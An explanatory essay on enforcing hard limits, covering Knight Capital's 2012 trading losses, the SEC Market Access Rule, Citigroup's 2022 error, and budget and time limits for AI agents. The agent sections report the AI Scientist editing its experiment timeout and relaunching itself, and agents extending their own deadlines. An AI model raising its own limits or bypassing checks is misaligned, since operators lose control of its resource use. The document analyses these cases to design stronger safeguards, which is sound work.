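A stockbroker can't accept a limiter that reacts seconds late, like Uber's, because trading software can send a thousand orders a second and each one may commit the firm's money. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that Knight had several limits in place, but none of them stopped the orders.

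### Four million trades from 212 orders

Knight's order router split customers' orders, known as *parent orders*, into smaller *child orders* for the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. The count enforced a kind of budget, since a parent order for 1,000 shares allowed trades in at most 1,000 shares.

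Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function earlier in the router's program and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working count and so sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

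In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74 it had a *short position* of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

Knight's staff made the problem worse while they looked for its cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. An automatic limit would have helped because it can stop orders before anyone understands the fault.

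### Why Knight's limits did not work

Knight put trades that it could not match to a customer's order into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit on its total positions. The unwanted trades went into this account, but Knight had not linked it to a firm-wide capital threshold that would make software refuse further orders. The router therefore kept sending orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so checking the account's limit before each order could have stopped the router within seconds.

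Knight had a limit and a meter but no enforcement point, and the meter was poor. Its main monitoring program counted positions only after trades were made. Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the program sent no automatic alerts, and staff had to know the limits already because it did not display them. It also fell behind during heavy trading and gave inaccurate reports. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

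Most of Knight's automatic checks on orders came before the router. They examined the customers' orders, which were valid, and the router then created the bad ones. One control capped how far the price of child orders could be from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A check has to come after the last component that can create or multiply actions.

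The firm also missed a warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

One Knight trading group had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not put a similar hard limit on the router.

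### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already required such a limit. It had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply fully by the end of November 2011. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The SEC's main concern in 2010 was *naked access*. Exchanges accept orders only from member brokers, but some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifying code, with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, calculates that a faulty program with such access could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes, assuming 1,000 orders a second and an average order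 of 300 shares at $20 a share.

Under the rule, a broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. The broker's systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed a threshold, before the order reaches the exchange. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The SEC gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, so a dollar threshold would miss the mistake and only a price check would catch it.

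Some firms asked the SEC to count only completed trades against the threshold. The SEC refused because a fast program can run up a large exposure before its first trades are complete. Suppose a customer with a $1 million threshold has bought $400,000 of shares and has another $500,000 of orders waiting at the exchange. A check based on completed trades would allow a new $300,000 order, since the total would be only $700,000. If all the orders then went through, the customer would have bought $1.2 million of shares. Counting every order when the customer enters it would block the new order, because it would raise the total from $900,000 to $1.2 million.

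This method overstates the exposure of traders who cancel most of their orders, so the SEC lets a broker discount waiting orders by the likelihood that they will go through, provided it keeps checking whether its estimates are accurate. If the broker in the example expected a tenth of orders to go through, it would count the $500,000 as $50,000 and the new order as $30,000, for a total of $480,000. The discount makes the threshold less strict, since the customer would still reach $1.2 million if every order went through.

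A broker may also divide a customer's threshold between exchanges. With a threshold of $1 million and five exchanges, it can set a limit of $200,000 at each. If the customer leaves part of one exchange's limit unused, the broker may not add that amount to another's. As with a rate limit split between servers, this keeps the customer within the total but blocks some orders that would have fit within it.

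### Why the customer may not hold the controls

The rule puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker's staff may adjust them, for example to raise a customer's credit limit during the day. An outside company can build and maintain the software if it is independent of the customer. Even then, the broker must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and only the broker may decide to change them.

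The SEC gave two reasons for requiring brokers to keep control of the limits themselves. A broker is legally responsible for every trade made under its identifying code and bears the immediate financial risk, and a failure could spread to other firms. The SEC considered this responsibility too great for a broker to leave the controls to anyone else, especially a customer who "in effect, would be policing itself".

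Several firms objected. One argued that customers' own risk software could be just as effective, and another that the delay from independent checks "could destroy the business model" of some traders. A third suggested letting a broker buy a customer's system and disable the customer's access. The SEC acknowledged that some customers had sophisticated systems but still barred brokers from relying on software that a customer had designed, built or maintained. The bar extends to design because a customer who wrote the software would still know its gaps after losing access, and might have left some on purpose.

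Customers may still add stricter limits of their own. The arrangement resembles the Linux hard limit, which an ordinary process can lower but not raise.

The rule has one exception for customers that are registered brokers. Such a customer often knows the final investor better than the broker with market access does, so that broker may assign it certain regulatory controls by written contract. These include watching for market manipulation and blocking investors from securities they may not trade. The exception does not cover the credit and capital thresholds, and the broker with market access remains responsible for the controls it assigns. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff later limited the exception to customers that are not trading for their own accounts, which again keeps a trader from supervising its own trades.

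A broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC found it defective. Better wording would probably not have helped Knight, because the reviews behind the certificate had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

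The rule was still in force in 2025, when the SEC asked for comments on extending its record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025). In March 2026, DFIN (2026), which sells compliance software, still described direct and exclusive control as a requirement.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, an order placed in error at Citigroup in London was subject to both hard and soft limits. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe how the order passed through the firm's systems.

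A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a European share index, worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the basket's value, which the program normally calculates by multiplying the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price and showed a value of minus 58 million. The trader was expecting 58 million and continued.

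The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible. Of these warnings, 65 concerned hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest concerned soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all by pressing a single button, which the system allowed without scrolling down.

One of the soft blocks was a $100 million limit on the basket's total value, the check best suited to this mistake. Its warning came at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, the warning was that the system could not find the total, so even a trader who read it would not have seen the $444 billion figure.

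The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and cancelled any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed more than half of the basket's value. A final box then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened | Orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
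| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after trading began, and the bank lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The sales would probably have been much larger if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread each order over the day. The algorithm was meant to get a good average price, but it also acted as a rate limit and gave the trader time to notice the mistake.

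The staff who monitored trading were not the first to notice the problem. The staff of the responsible desk were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. While Citigroup's own orders were trading, the covering desk was checking newswires to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

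The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but the firm didn't add one in London until 11 days after the error, at the same level. That limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would still allow a basket fifty times too large.

### How Citigroup's limits became looser

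Some of Citigroup's other limits had weakened over the years. One control suspended trading in a stock after a 5 per cent price move. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5 per cent. An increase made for a temporary reason should have an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless someone renews the increase.

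In another Citigroup system, traders could change their own limit. The PRA reports that equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value for automatic price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases. The firm's policy required approval from a risk council, but the traders did not know this. The software accepted the changes without approval, so in practice the limit was soft for the traders it was supposed to restrain.

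Citigroup turned off a third limit by accident. In January 2021 its technicians switched off some checks in its order router because an earlier system already performed them, and a software bug also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. In May the router began to send about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. Because the duplicate check was off, it did not alert the monitoring teams. As with Knight's router, an upstream check did not protect against orders that a later component created.

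### What carries over to software agents

The position of the check also matters for an agent. If the shop's mail agent sends one message to a mailing list with 5,000 members, a counter in the mail tool records only one message. The counter has to be where the server sends the individual copies. The Citigroup error is also a reason not to give an agent a tool with an "override warnings" option, because an agent confident in a wrong figure would have as much reason to use it as the trader had.

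Other parts of the trading rules are harder to copy. A broker can express nearly every order in dollars, add the orders up and compare the total with a threshold. An agent may send messages, delete files and buy services within a single task, and these actions have no common unit. Its operator can set a separate budget for each kind of action, but then no single number limits the total harm. Even in trading, the common unit depends on price data, and Citigroup's warning about the basket was useless without that data. A check should refuse any action whose size it cannot calculate.

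Financial positions are also easier to undo. Knight's loss was about 7 per cent of the value of its unwanted positions, because it could sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold. The shop can't recall a confidential file once a stranger has received it. For actions that can't be undone, a budget has to be small enough that the operator could accept the loss if all of it were used.

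The Market Access Rule also relies on a broker that is legally responsible for each order and can lose its own money. Responsibility for an agent may be less clear if one company trains the model, another runs the agent and a third provides the service it uses, because each may expect another to check. Naming a responsible party would help but would not be enough. Knight was responsible for its orders and paid for the losses itself, yet it had not connected the $2 million limit to anything that could stop the orders.

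## The AI Scientist and the time limit it edited

In 2024, an automated research system ran into a time limit on its experiments. Unlike Knight's position limit, this one did stop the activity it covered, and the system responded by trying to change the limit.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. A language model proposes an idea in machine learning, tests it by changing and running experiment code, and writes a paper about the results. Sakana AI put the cost at about $15 per paper. The model starts from a working script called `experiment.py`. According to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, a coding assistant edits the script up to five times, and the harness runs each version. In that test the system never got working code for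 five of its twelve ideas, so repairing failed scripts was a large part of its work.

### Three incidents

In one run, the model added a command that made the experiment launch itself again, and the number of Python processes grew until someone intervened. In another run, it saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network it was training, after every update step. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

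In the third incident, the researchers allowed two hours for each experiment. When some experiments ran over, the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reproduces an edit that changed the limit from two hours to four.

Chris Lu, the lead author of the 2024 paper, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attempts to extend the limit were unsuccessful, but he did not explain why. If the script contained the only timer, a correct edit should have worked, so either the model made a mistake or a second timer outside the script stopped the run.

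### Which code did it change?

Sakana AI's page said that the system had tried to "modify its own code", and the press repeated this. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* quoted an Ars Technica report that described the system as "modifying its own code". The version of the report quoted in NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) has "attempting to modify its own experiment code". The first wording suggests that the system rewrote the program that controlled it, whereas the second describes a change to a file it had been asked to edit.

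Critics who compared Sakana AI's screenshots with the released code argued for the second reading. The timing code in the screenshot resembles code in the released experiment scripts, down to a variable name, and looks nothing like the timer in the harness. The released prompts contain no mention of the time limit and no instruction to leave any part of the script alone. The critics also offered an innocent explanation for the relaunching. According to the prompt, a certain command would run after each change, and the model may have interpreted this as a request to put the command in the script. They considered the checkpoints merely wasteful.

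The critics' reconstruction is probably right. The released scripts contain no timeout at the place shown in the screenshot, which suggests that the edit came from an earlier version, and that version could have included a warning. But Lu's account supports the critics. He told The Stack that the team never mentioned the limit in the prompts and that the model "was just trying to debug issues". The model apparently learned of the limit from an error message saying that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds. Raising a timeout is an ordinary way to repair a script, though often a lazy one.

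The later account by Dharna and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the AI Scientist, makes the episode sound more like an escape. It says the code ran in a "controlled sandbox", an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, whereas the 2024 paper described "minimal direct sandboxing". The 2024 description is more credible because the researchers wrote it soon after the events and it reflected badly on their own precautions.

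The case is therefore weak evidence that a model will knowingly break a rule, and whether to expect AI systems to seek resources is a separate question. But on either reading, a limit stored in a file that the system may edit is a soft limit, because a model could override it deliberately or mistake it for ordinary code and override it without realising.

### Giving the clock to a parent process

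A timer inside an experiment script might look like this:

```python
start = time.time()
for step in range(steps):
    train_one_step()
    if time.time() - start > 7200:
        break
```

The limit, the meter and the enforcement point are all in the editable file. Changing 7200 to 14400 raises the limit from two hours to four, and a model that rewrites the loop for some other reason could drop the check by accident. The check is also unreliable when nobody edits it, because it runs only between steps. If each step takes 50 minutes, the loop stops after 150 minutes, half an hour late, and if a step hangs, the loop never stops.

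The solution is to have a separate parent process start the experiment as its child and hold the clock.

1. The parent reads the limit from a settings file that the child's account cannot change, and notes the time on its own clock.
2. It starts `experiment.py` under a separate user account and in a control group of its own.
3. It waits until the experiment ends or 7,200 seconds have passed.
4. If the time runs out, it kills every process in the group.
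5. It tells the model that the run reached a fixed limit, and returns any results the script had saved.

The model can still edit every line of `experiment.py`, but even if it writes 14,400 there, the parent stops the run after 7,200 seconds. The separate account keeps the experiment from killing the parent, since an ordinary Unix process can kill other processes that run under the same account. Killing the whole group also stops the copies that an experiment would leave running if it had relaunched itself.

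The parent also needs a limit on total time, since five two-hour runs add up to ten hours for one idea. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes another automated research system, which has both kinds of limit. Each attempt to run and debug the code may take up to 90 minutes, and all attempts together may take up to six hours, enough for four full-length attempts. The system also limits the cost of language-model calls to $1 per attempt and the total cost to $10.

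Some experiments need more time than others, so the same fixed limit doesn't suit every run. In the system described in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), the coding agent sets its own timeout, up to a hard ceiling. Unix likewise places a soft limit below a hard one. The agent can give a quick test two minutes and a slow statistical model an hour, and no run can exceed the ceiling even if the agent chooses badly.

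### What Sakana AI recommended and changed

The 2024 paper recommended running the system in a container, limiting its storage, and restricting its internet access to Semantic Scholar, a search service for research papers. A copy of the released code, *AI Scientist*, includes a similar warning, leaving whoever runs the code to take the precautions.

A storage limit would have capped the space used by checkpoints, and a container with a process limit would have capped the relaunching. But a container alone does not protect a timer inside the script, because the model can still edit the script. The released code avoids this problem by keeping the time limit in the harness, in a file that the model apparently cannot modify.

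Making the script read-only would also protect the timer, but then the system could not do any experiments. The paper gives another reason to let the model edit the script. The researchers had forgotten to create a results directory for one set of experiments, and in every run that produced a paper, the model noticed the error and fixed it. If the clock runs outside the script, the model can make such repairs and the time limit still holds.

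In the next version, the model can write the experiment script from scratch, so it would also write any timer inside the script. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a tree of experiments in which the system runs each new script immediately in a Python interpreter. If the script fails, the system records the error and marks that branch as buggy. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the papers improved as the system ran more experiments in the tree. Anyone running the system therefore has a reason to allow more computing time, and should set that limit outside the script.

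Newer research agents from other groups have more of the protections built in. *ScienceClaw* (2026) describes one that runs generated code in a separate process with a time limit. The agent in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) runs each experiment in its own container with 8 gigabytes of memory and a default timeout of five to ten minutes. It also checks the code before running it and forbids common calls that start other programs, which should catch a script that relaunches itself in the usual way. The check may miss unusual calls, but the container's limits still apply to them.

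### Limits in an evaluation harness

Researchers who test AI agents also need limits because an agent can get stuck on a task and keep spending money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for such tests. Its main program calls the model and keeps the counts, while the agent's commands can run in a separate sandbox. The person who launches the test sets the limits as parameters.

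The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* documents six limits for each *sample*, a single attempt at a task.

| Limit | What Inspect counts | When Inspect checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Clock time | When time runs out, at the next point where the code can stop |
| Working time | Clock time minus time spent waiting | Periodically, for example at model calls |
| Messages | All messages in the conversation | At model calls and when the conversation changes |
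| Turns | Model calls | As it records each call |
| Tokens | All tokens, output tokens only, or a weighted mix | At model calls |
| Cost | Dollars, calculated from token prices | At model calls |

When a sample reaches a limit, Inspect ends it and scores whatever the agent has produced, usually as incorrect. A researcher can also limit a single sub-agent. If the main agent uses that sub-agent as a tool, the main agent gets a message that the limit was reached and can continue.

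The agent cannot override these limits, but some are only approximate. The token limit covers the whole sample and does not restrict the length of any one answer. If the limit is 500,000 tokens and the agent has used 495,000, a call that reads 40,000 tokens and writes 5,000 brings the total to 540,000. A separate setting limits how much the model can write in one call, which reduces the possible excess.

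Working time excludes delays the agent did not cause, such as waiting for a busy model provider or for a person to approve an action. It has a larger gap because Inspect cannot track all the work in a sandbox and may count an agent as waiting while its commands are still running. The documentation therefore tells researchers always to set a clock limit too, and gives an example with 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of clock time.

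Inspect's cost limit depends on prices that the researcher supplies. If a model in the test has no price, Inspect gives an error, which is safer than counting that model's calls as free.

A researcher's own code can also suspend some limits. Inspect itself suspends them for programs that monitor the agent or approve its actions, so that supervision does not use up the agent's budget. A sample can therefore cost more than its cost limit. Code that the agent runs in the sandbox cannot suspend the working-time limit, because only the main program can call the function that suspends it.

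When limits are nested in Inspect, tokens count toward every limit in force, as memory does in nested control groups. For messages, Inspect checks only the innermost limit, so a section of the researcher's code can loosen or remove the message limit around it. This is convenient when the researcher writes all the code, but it would be unsafe if an agent could write that section.

A list of settings can also make a test look stricter than it is. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) describes a test that limits the agent to one hour, 200 messages and 200 tool calls. The harness stops the agent after an hour and grades whatever it has submitted, and no single command may run for more than 40 minutes. But the harness has no separate check on tool calls because, according to the paper, each call adds messages and the agent reaches the message limit first.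 If someone later raised the message limit to 2,000, the stated tool-call limit would not stop the agent from making more than 200 calls.

### Agents that keep their own time

The researchers in that test also tell the agent its time, token and message budgets so that it can plan. However, an agent can get its own budget wrong without trying to gain time. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five research projects in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft. Usage limits interrupted the work several times, and a management program sent a message each time the agent could resume. In three of the five runs, after the software shortened the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. In one run it noticed the error and withdrew the extra entry.

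A four-minute overrun in a working day is trivial, but an agent that repeated the mistake at every interruption could overrun by much more. The researchers took all their times from the management program's records, so the errors did not affect the results.

Agents also stop early. In the two projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could check their remaining tokens, computing resources and time at any point. Both projects used less than half of their model-call budget, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper. The researchers suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from human data. Two projects are too few to show how common this is, but agents that can see their budget may need reminders to use it in addition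 to a limit.

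## Sixty-three cases of agents overrunning their budgets

Many agents run on open-source frameworks (ready-made software that connects a model to its tools) whose spending limits are weaker than Inspect's or absent. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents on such frameworks using more tokens or money than their users intended. The reports come from 21 projects and date from 2023 to April 2026. Khan treats them as accidents, with no attacker involved.

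### How Khan found and sorted the reports

Khan searched the public GitHub pages where users report faults. A project qualified if it had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or already had a report about runaway costs. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates and kept 110. These are 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

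The catalogue is good evidence that the problem recurs in software written by different teams. It cannot show how common the problem is, because Khan chose projects partly for having it and had no count of the runs that stayed within budget. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost keywords and found candidate cases in 12. That makes it less likely that the search terms created the pattern, although only one person classified these cases, often from little more than a title and a first comment.

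The dollar amounts are also a poor guide to the typical loss, because one user's unintended bill of about $2,150 makes up most of the recorded total. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but people were also using far more agents, so Khan does not infer a trend.

A second rater, who had not seen Khan's classifications, sorted the entries again under four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. The two agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4 per cent. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so Khan reports *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for it:

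kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each label occurred, chance alone would produce about 35 per cent agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is a high score, but it covers only the four labels. The raters' labels include 82 bugs, and Khan picked out the 63 confirmed overruns in a separate grouping that the test did not score.

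Khan also sorted the 110 entries by mechanism. The largest groups are retry loops (27), costs that users could not see (22) and growing context (13), while missing caps account for 12 and sub-agents for 11. Kappa for this sorting was only 0.44. In one case, a user wanted to stop a program from retrying after a timeout, but the program ignored the setting, so a rater had to choose between a retry loop and an ignored option. Khan also writes, in discussing limitations, that only one person assigned the mechanisms, which contradicts the 0.44. The groups are useful for describing what goes wrong, but their sizes are rough.

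### Loops and missing caps

One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that shortens long conversations. Anthropic fixed the fault two days after the report, and Khan found other projects that fixed theirs within a day. Khan found no case in which a developer caught an overrun before it cost a user money, but the sample was unlikely to include one because people rarely report overruns that cost them nothing.

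A spending cap would have stopped the loop at a known cost, whatever caused it. Many frameworks instead offer a limit on the number of steps, and the catalogue includes users of two popular frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, who relied on a step limit to control costs. Khan tested how well this works by running an agent that keeps retrying after an error, with an intended spending cap of $0.0054. The table shows average spending as a percentage of that cap.

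| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (LangGraph) | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| 4 turns (AutoGen) | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Dollars, checked after each call (LiteLLM) | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Dollars, reserved before each call (Khan's own library) | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The same four turns cost 28 times as much with one model as with another, because the models differ in price and in how much they write. A step limit stops an endless loop, but its user can't tell in advance how much the permitted steps will cost.

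LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to model providers, counted dollars and still exceeded the cap with all three models. It could record a call's cost only when the call returned, so it let through one call too many. Microsoft's *TokenOps* makes a similar objection to monthly budgets, which act on a total that nobody knows until the expensive run is over. That objection applies to totals added up later, but a monthly cap that software checks before every call could stop the run, though perhaps only after it had used the whole month's money.

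Khan's library avoids the extra call by *reservation*: it sets aside the most a call could cost before the call is made, then returns what was not used. It never exceeded the cap, but it achieved the 0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 only by preventing the agent from doing anything. The largest possible cost of the first call was already above the cap, so the library refused the call.

A framework can also have a suitable limit but fail to apply it when it should. A user of Mastra, another framework, found that its token limiter did not run on every pass through the agent's loop. This violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

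### Why the hundredth call costs more than the first

A model does not retain earlier calls, so the software around it usually resends the whole conversation each time. In an example from the FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage cloud spending, a customer asks a chatbot a six-token question on the third turn. The application sends 61 tokens because it must also include the first two turns.

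Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. The first call reads 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the hundredth 100,000. After *n* turns the model has read

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens,

which comes to 5.05 million for 100 turns. A hundred separate questions of 1,000 tokens each would need only 100,000. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the long conversation costs $15.15 and the separate questions cost 30 cents, yet a cap of 100 calls allows both. Lowering the cap to 50 calls would cut the conversation's cost to about a quarter, but it would also stop an agent that needed 60 short calls.

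Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Khan cites Anthropic as charging one tenth of the normal rate for repeated text. In the example, 4.95 million of the 5.05 million tokens are repeats, so the bill could fall to the price of about 595,000 tokens, or $1.79. Even with this discount, the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of turns once repeated text accounts for most of it.

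Real conversations grow less evenly. In Mastra, a second model, which observes the agent's work, read up to 2 million tokens in a single call during runs with many tool calls. A LangChain user sent one image, which the software had converted to 254,201 tokens of text, about 31 times what the model could accept.

The software could drop old parts of the conversation, but the maintainers of smolagents, another framework, decided against it because the agent might then make mistakes that nobody would notice. A cap on tokens or dollars leaves the conversation intact until the budget runs out. An operator who caps the number of calls instead also needs to limit the length of each call. An agent limited to a hundred calls of at most 20,000 tokens each can read no more than 2 million tokens.

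### Meters with missing figures

A cap on tokens or dollars depends on the provider's usage figures, which are sometimes missing or wrong. Four reports from users of Pydantic AI, a Python framework, describe such errors. If a user cancels an answer while the model is still sending it piece by piece, the final message with the token count may also never arrive, although the provider still charges for the tokens.

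Khan simulated the effect on a budget of $0.02, using data from 1,000 real calls. With accurate reports, none of 1,000 simulated sessions exceeded the budget. When the provider reported only half the true cost, 666 did, by smaller amounts on average because the cautious reservations absorbed part of the error. When it reported only a fifth, every session exceeded the budget, and the average session spent more than twice its budget. The budget software did not detect the overruns because it received only the reported figures.

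Checking the meter against the provider's actual bill every three calls made the overruns smaller. When the meter reported a fifth of the true cost, 593 sessions still went over budget, but the average excess fell from 138 to 23 per cent of the budget. An operator needs up-to-date billing figures for this, since a bill that arrives a day later would be too late for an hour-long run.

### Two sub-agents with the same five dollars

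An agent often hands parts of a task to sub-agents that work at the same time. Suppose the main agent has $5 left and starts two of them. Both look up the balance, see $5, and each starts work that costs $4. Together they spend $8 and exceed the cap by $3, although each checked the balance correctly.

The shop's mail server had the same weakness, because two messages sent at the same time could both pass the check when the count was 49. The gap between checking a count and updating it is much longer with model calls. A web server may need a few thousandths of a second, but a model call can take many seconds or minutes, and a program that records the cost afterwards shows an outdated balance for all that time.

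To reproduce the fault, Khan had three sub-agents share a tiny budget. The software estimated beforehand that each call would cost 31 thousandths of a cent, and each actually cost 23. Khan ran each version 30 times.

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| A separate share of 20 for each sub-agent | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
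| A separate share of 33 for each sub-agent | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

The *lock* lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and deduct its estimate. The first sub-agent reserved 31, which left 29, so the other two could not start. After the first call finished, the software returned the unused 8 and the balance rose to 37, enough for another call. The program would therefore have done more work on the same budget if its sub-agents had waited and tried again.

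Separate shares need no lock, because no two sub-agents draw on the same money. But like a broker's threshold divided between exchanges, they can block spending that the total would allow, as in the version with shares of 20. A shared balance can be divided unevenly. When Khan connected the library to Rig, a working agent framework, four sub-agents stayed within a shared budget of five cents, but one made 11 calls and another only 2, because the software handled requests in the order they arrived.

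The 30-in-30 result amounts to only one demonstration, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer in every run. The unprotected version fails whenever the three calls together cost more than the budget and all three sub-agents check it before any of them records its spending. How often that happens in practice depends on the program. A separate test of the reservation method is better evidence that it works, because the model's answers varied more and none of the 160 runs went over budget.

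Khan's library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses a value twice. The library applies this check to budgets, so a programmer who gives the same budget to two sub-agents, or keeps using a budget after dividing it, gets an error before the program runs. Khan concedes that a correct lock in Python works just as well, but a programmer can forget to add the lock.

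This protects against a careless programmer more than against the agent. Any part of the program that can create a budget can create another one, so Khan restricts that power to a short list of approved files. A coding agent that could edit those files could raise its own limit. Khan considers limits on the provider's servers stronger where they exist, because no program on the customer's side can bypass them. But these limits usually cover a whole account and cannot add up spending across several providers.

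### What a cautious estimate costs

To reserve money for a call, software has to estimate the cost before the model writes anything. Khan's default method for some providers assumes that the answer will be as long as the settings allow and that every byte of the prompt is a token, although most tokens are several bytes long. For Anthropic's models, it also doubles the estimate, because the provider adds text to the prompt and the estimate without doubling was once too low by a factor of 1.88.

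The default therefore reserves about 4 to 6 times what calls actually cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates pulled the average up. The software returns the excess after each call, so an agent that makes one call at a time is hardly affected until its budget is nearly gone, but sub-agents working in parallel are affected sooner. If a call costs 10 cents and the software reserves 50, a budget of $5 covers 10 calls at once instead of 50.

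In Khan's test with Rig, a single agent with a five-cent limit completed 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the software refused the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price, but the software reserved just over a cent per task, about 5.6 times the actual cost, so none fitted.

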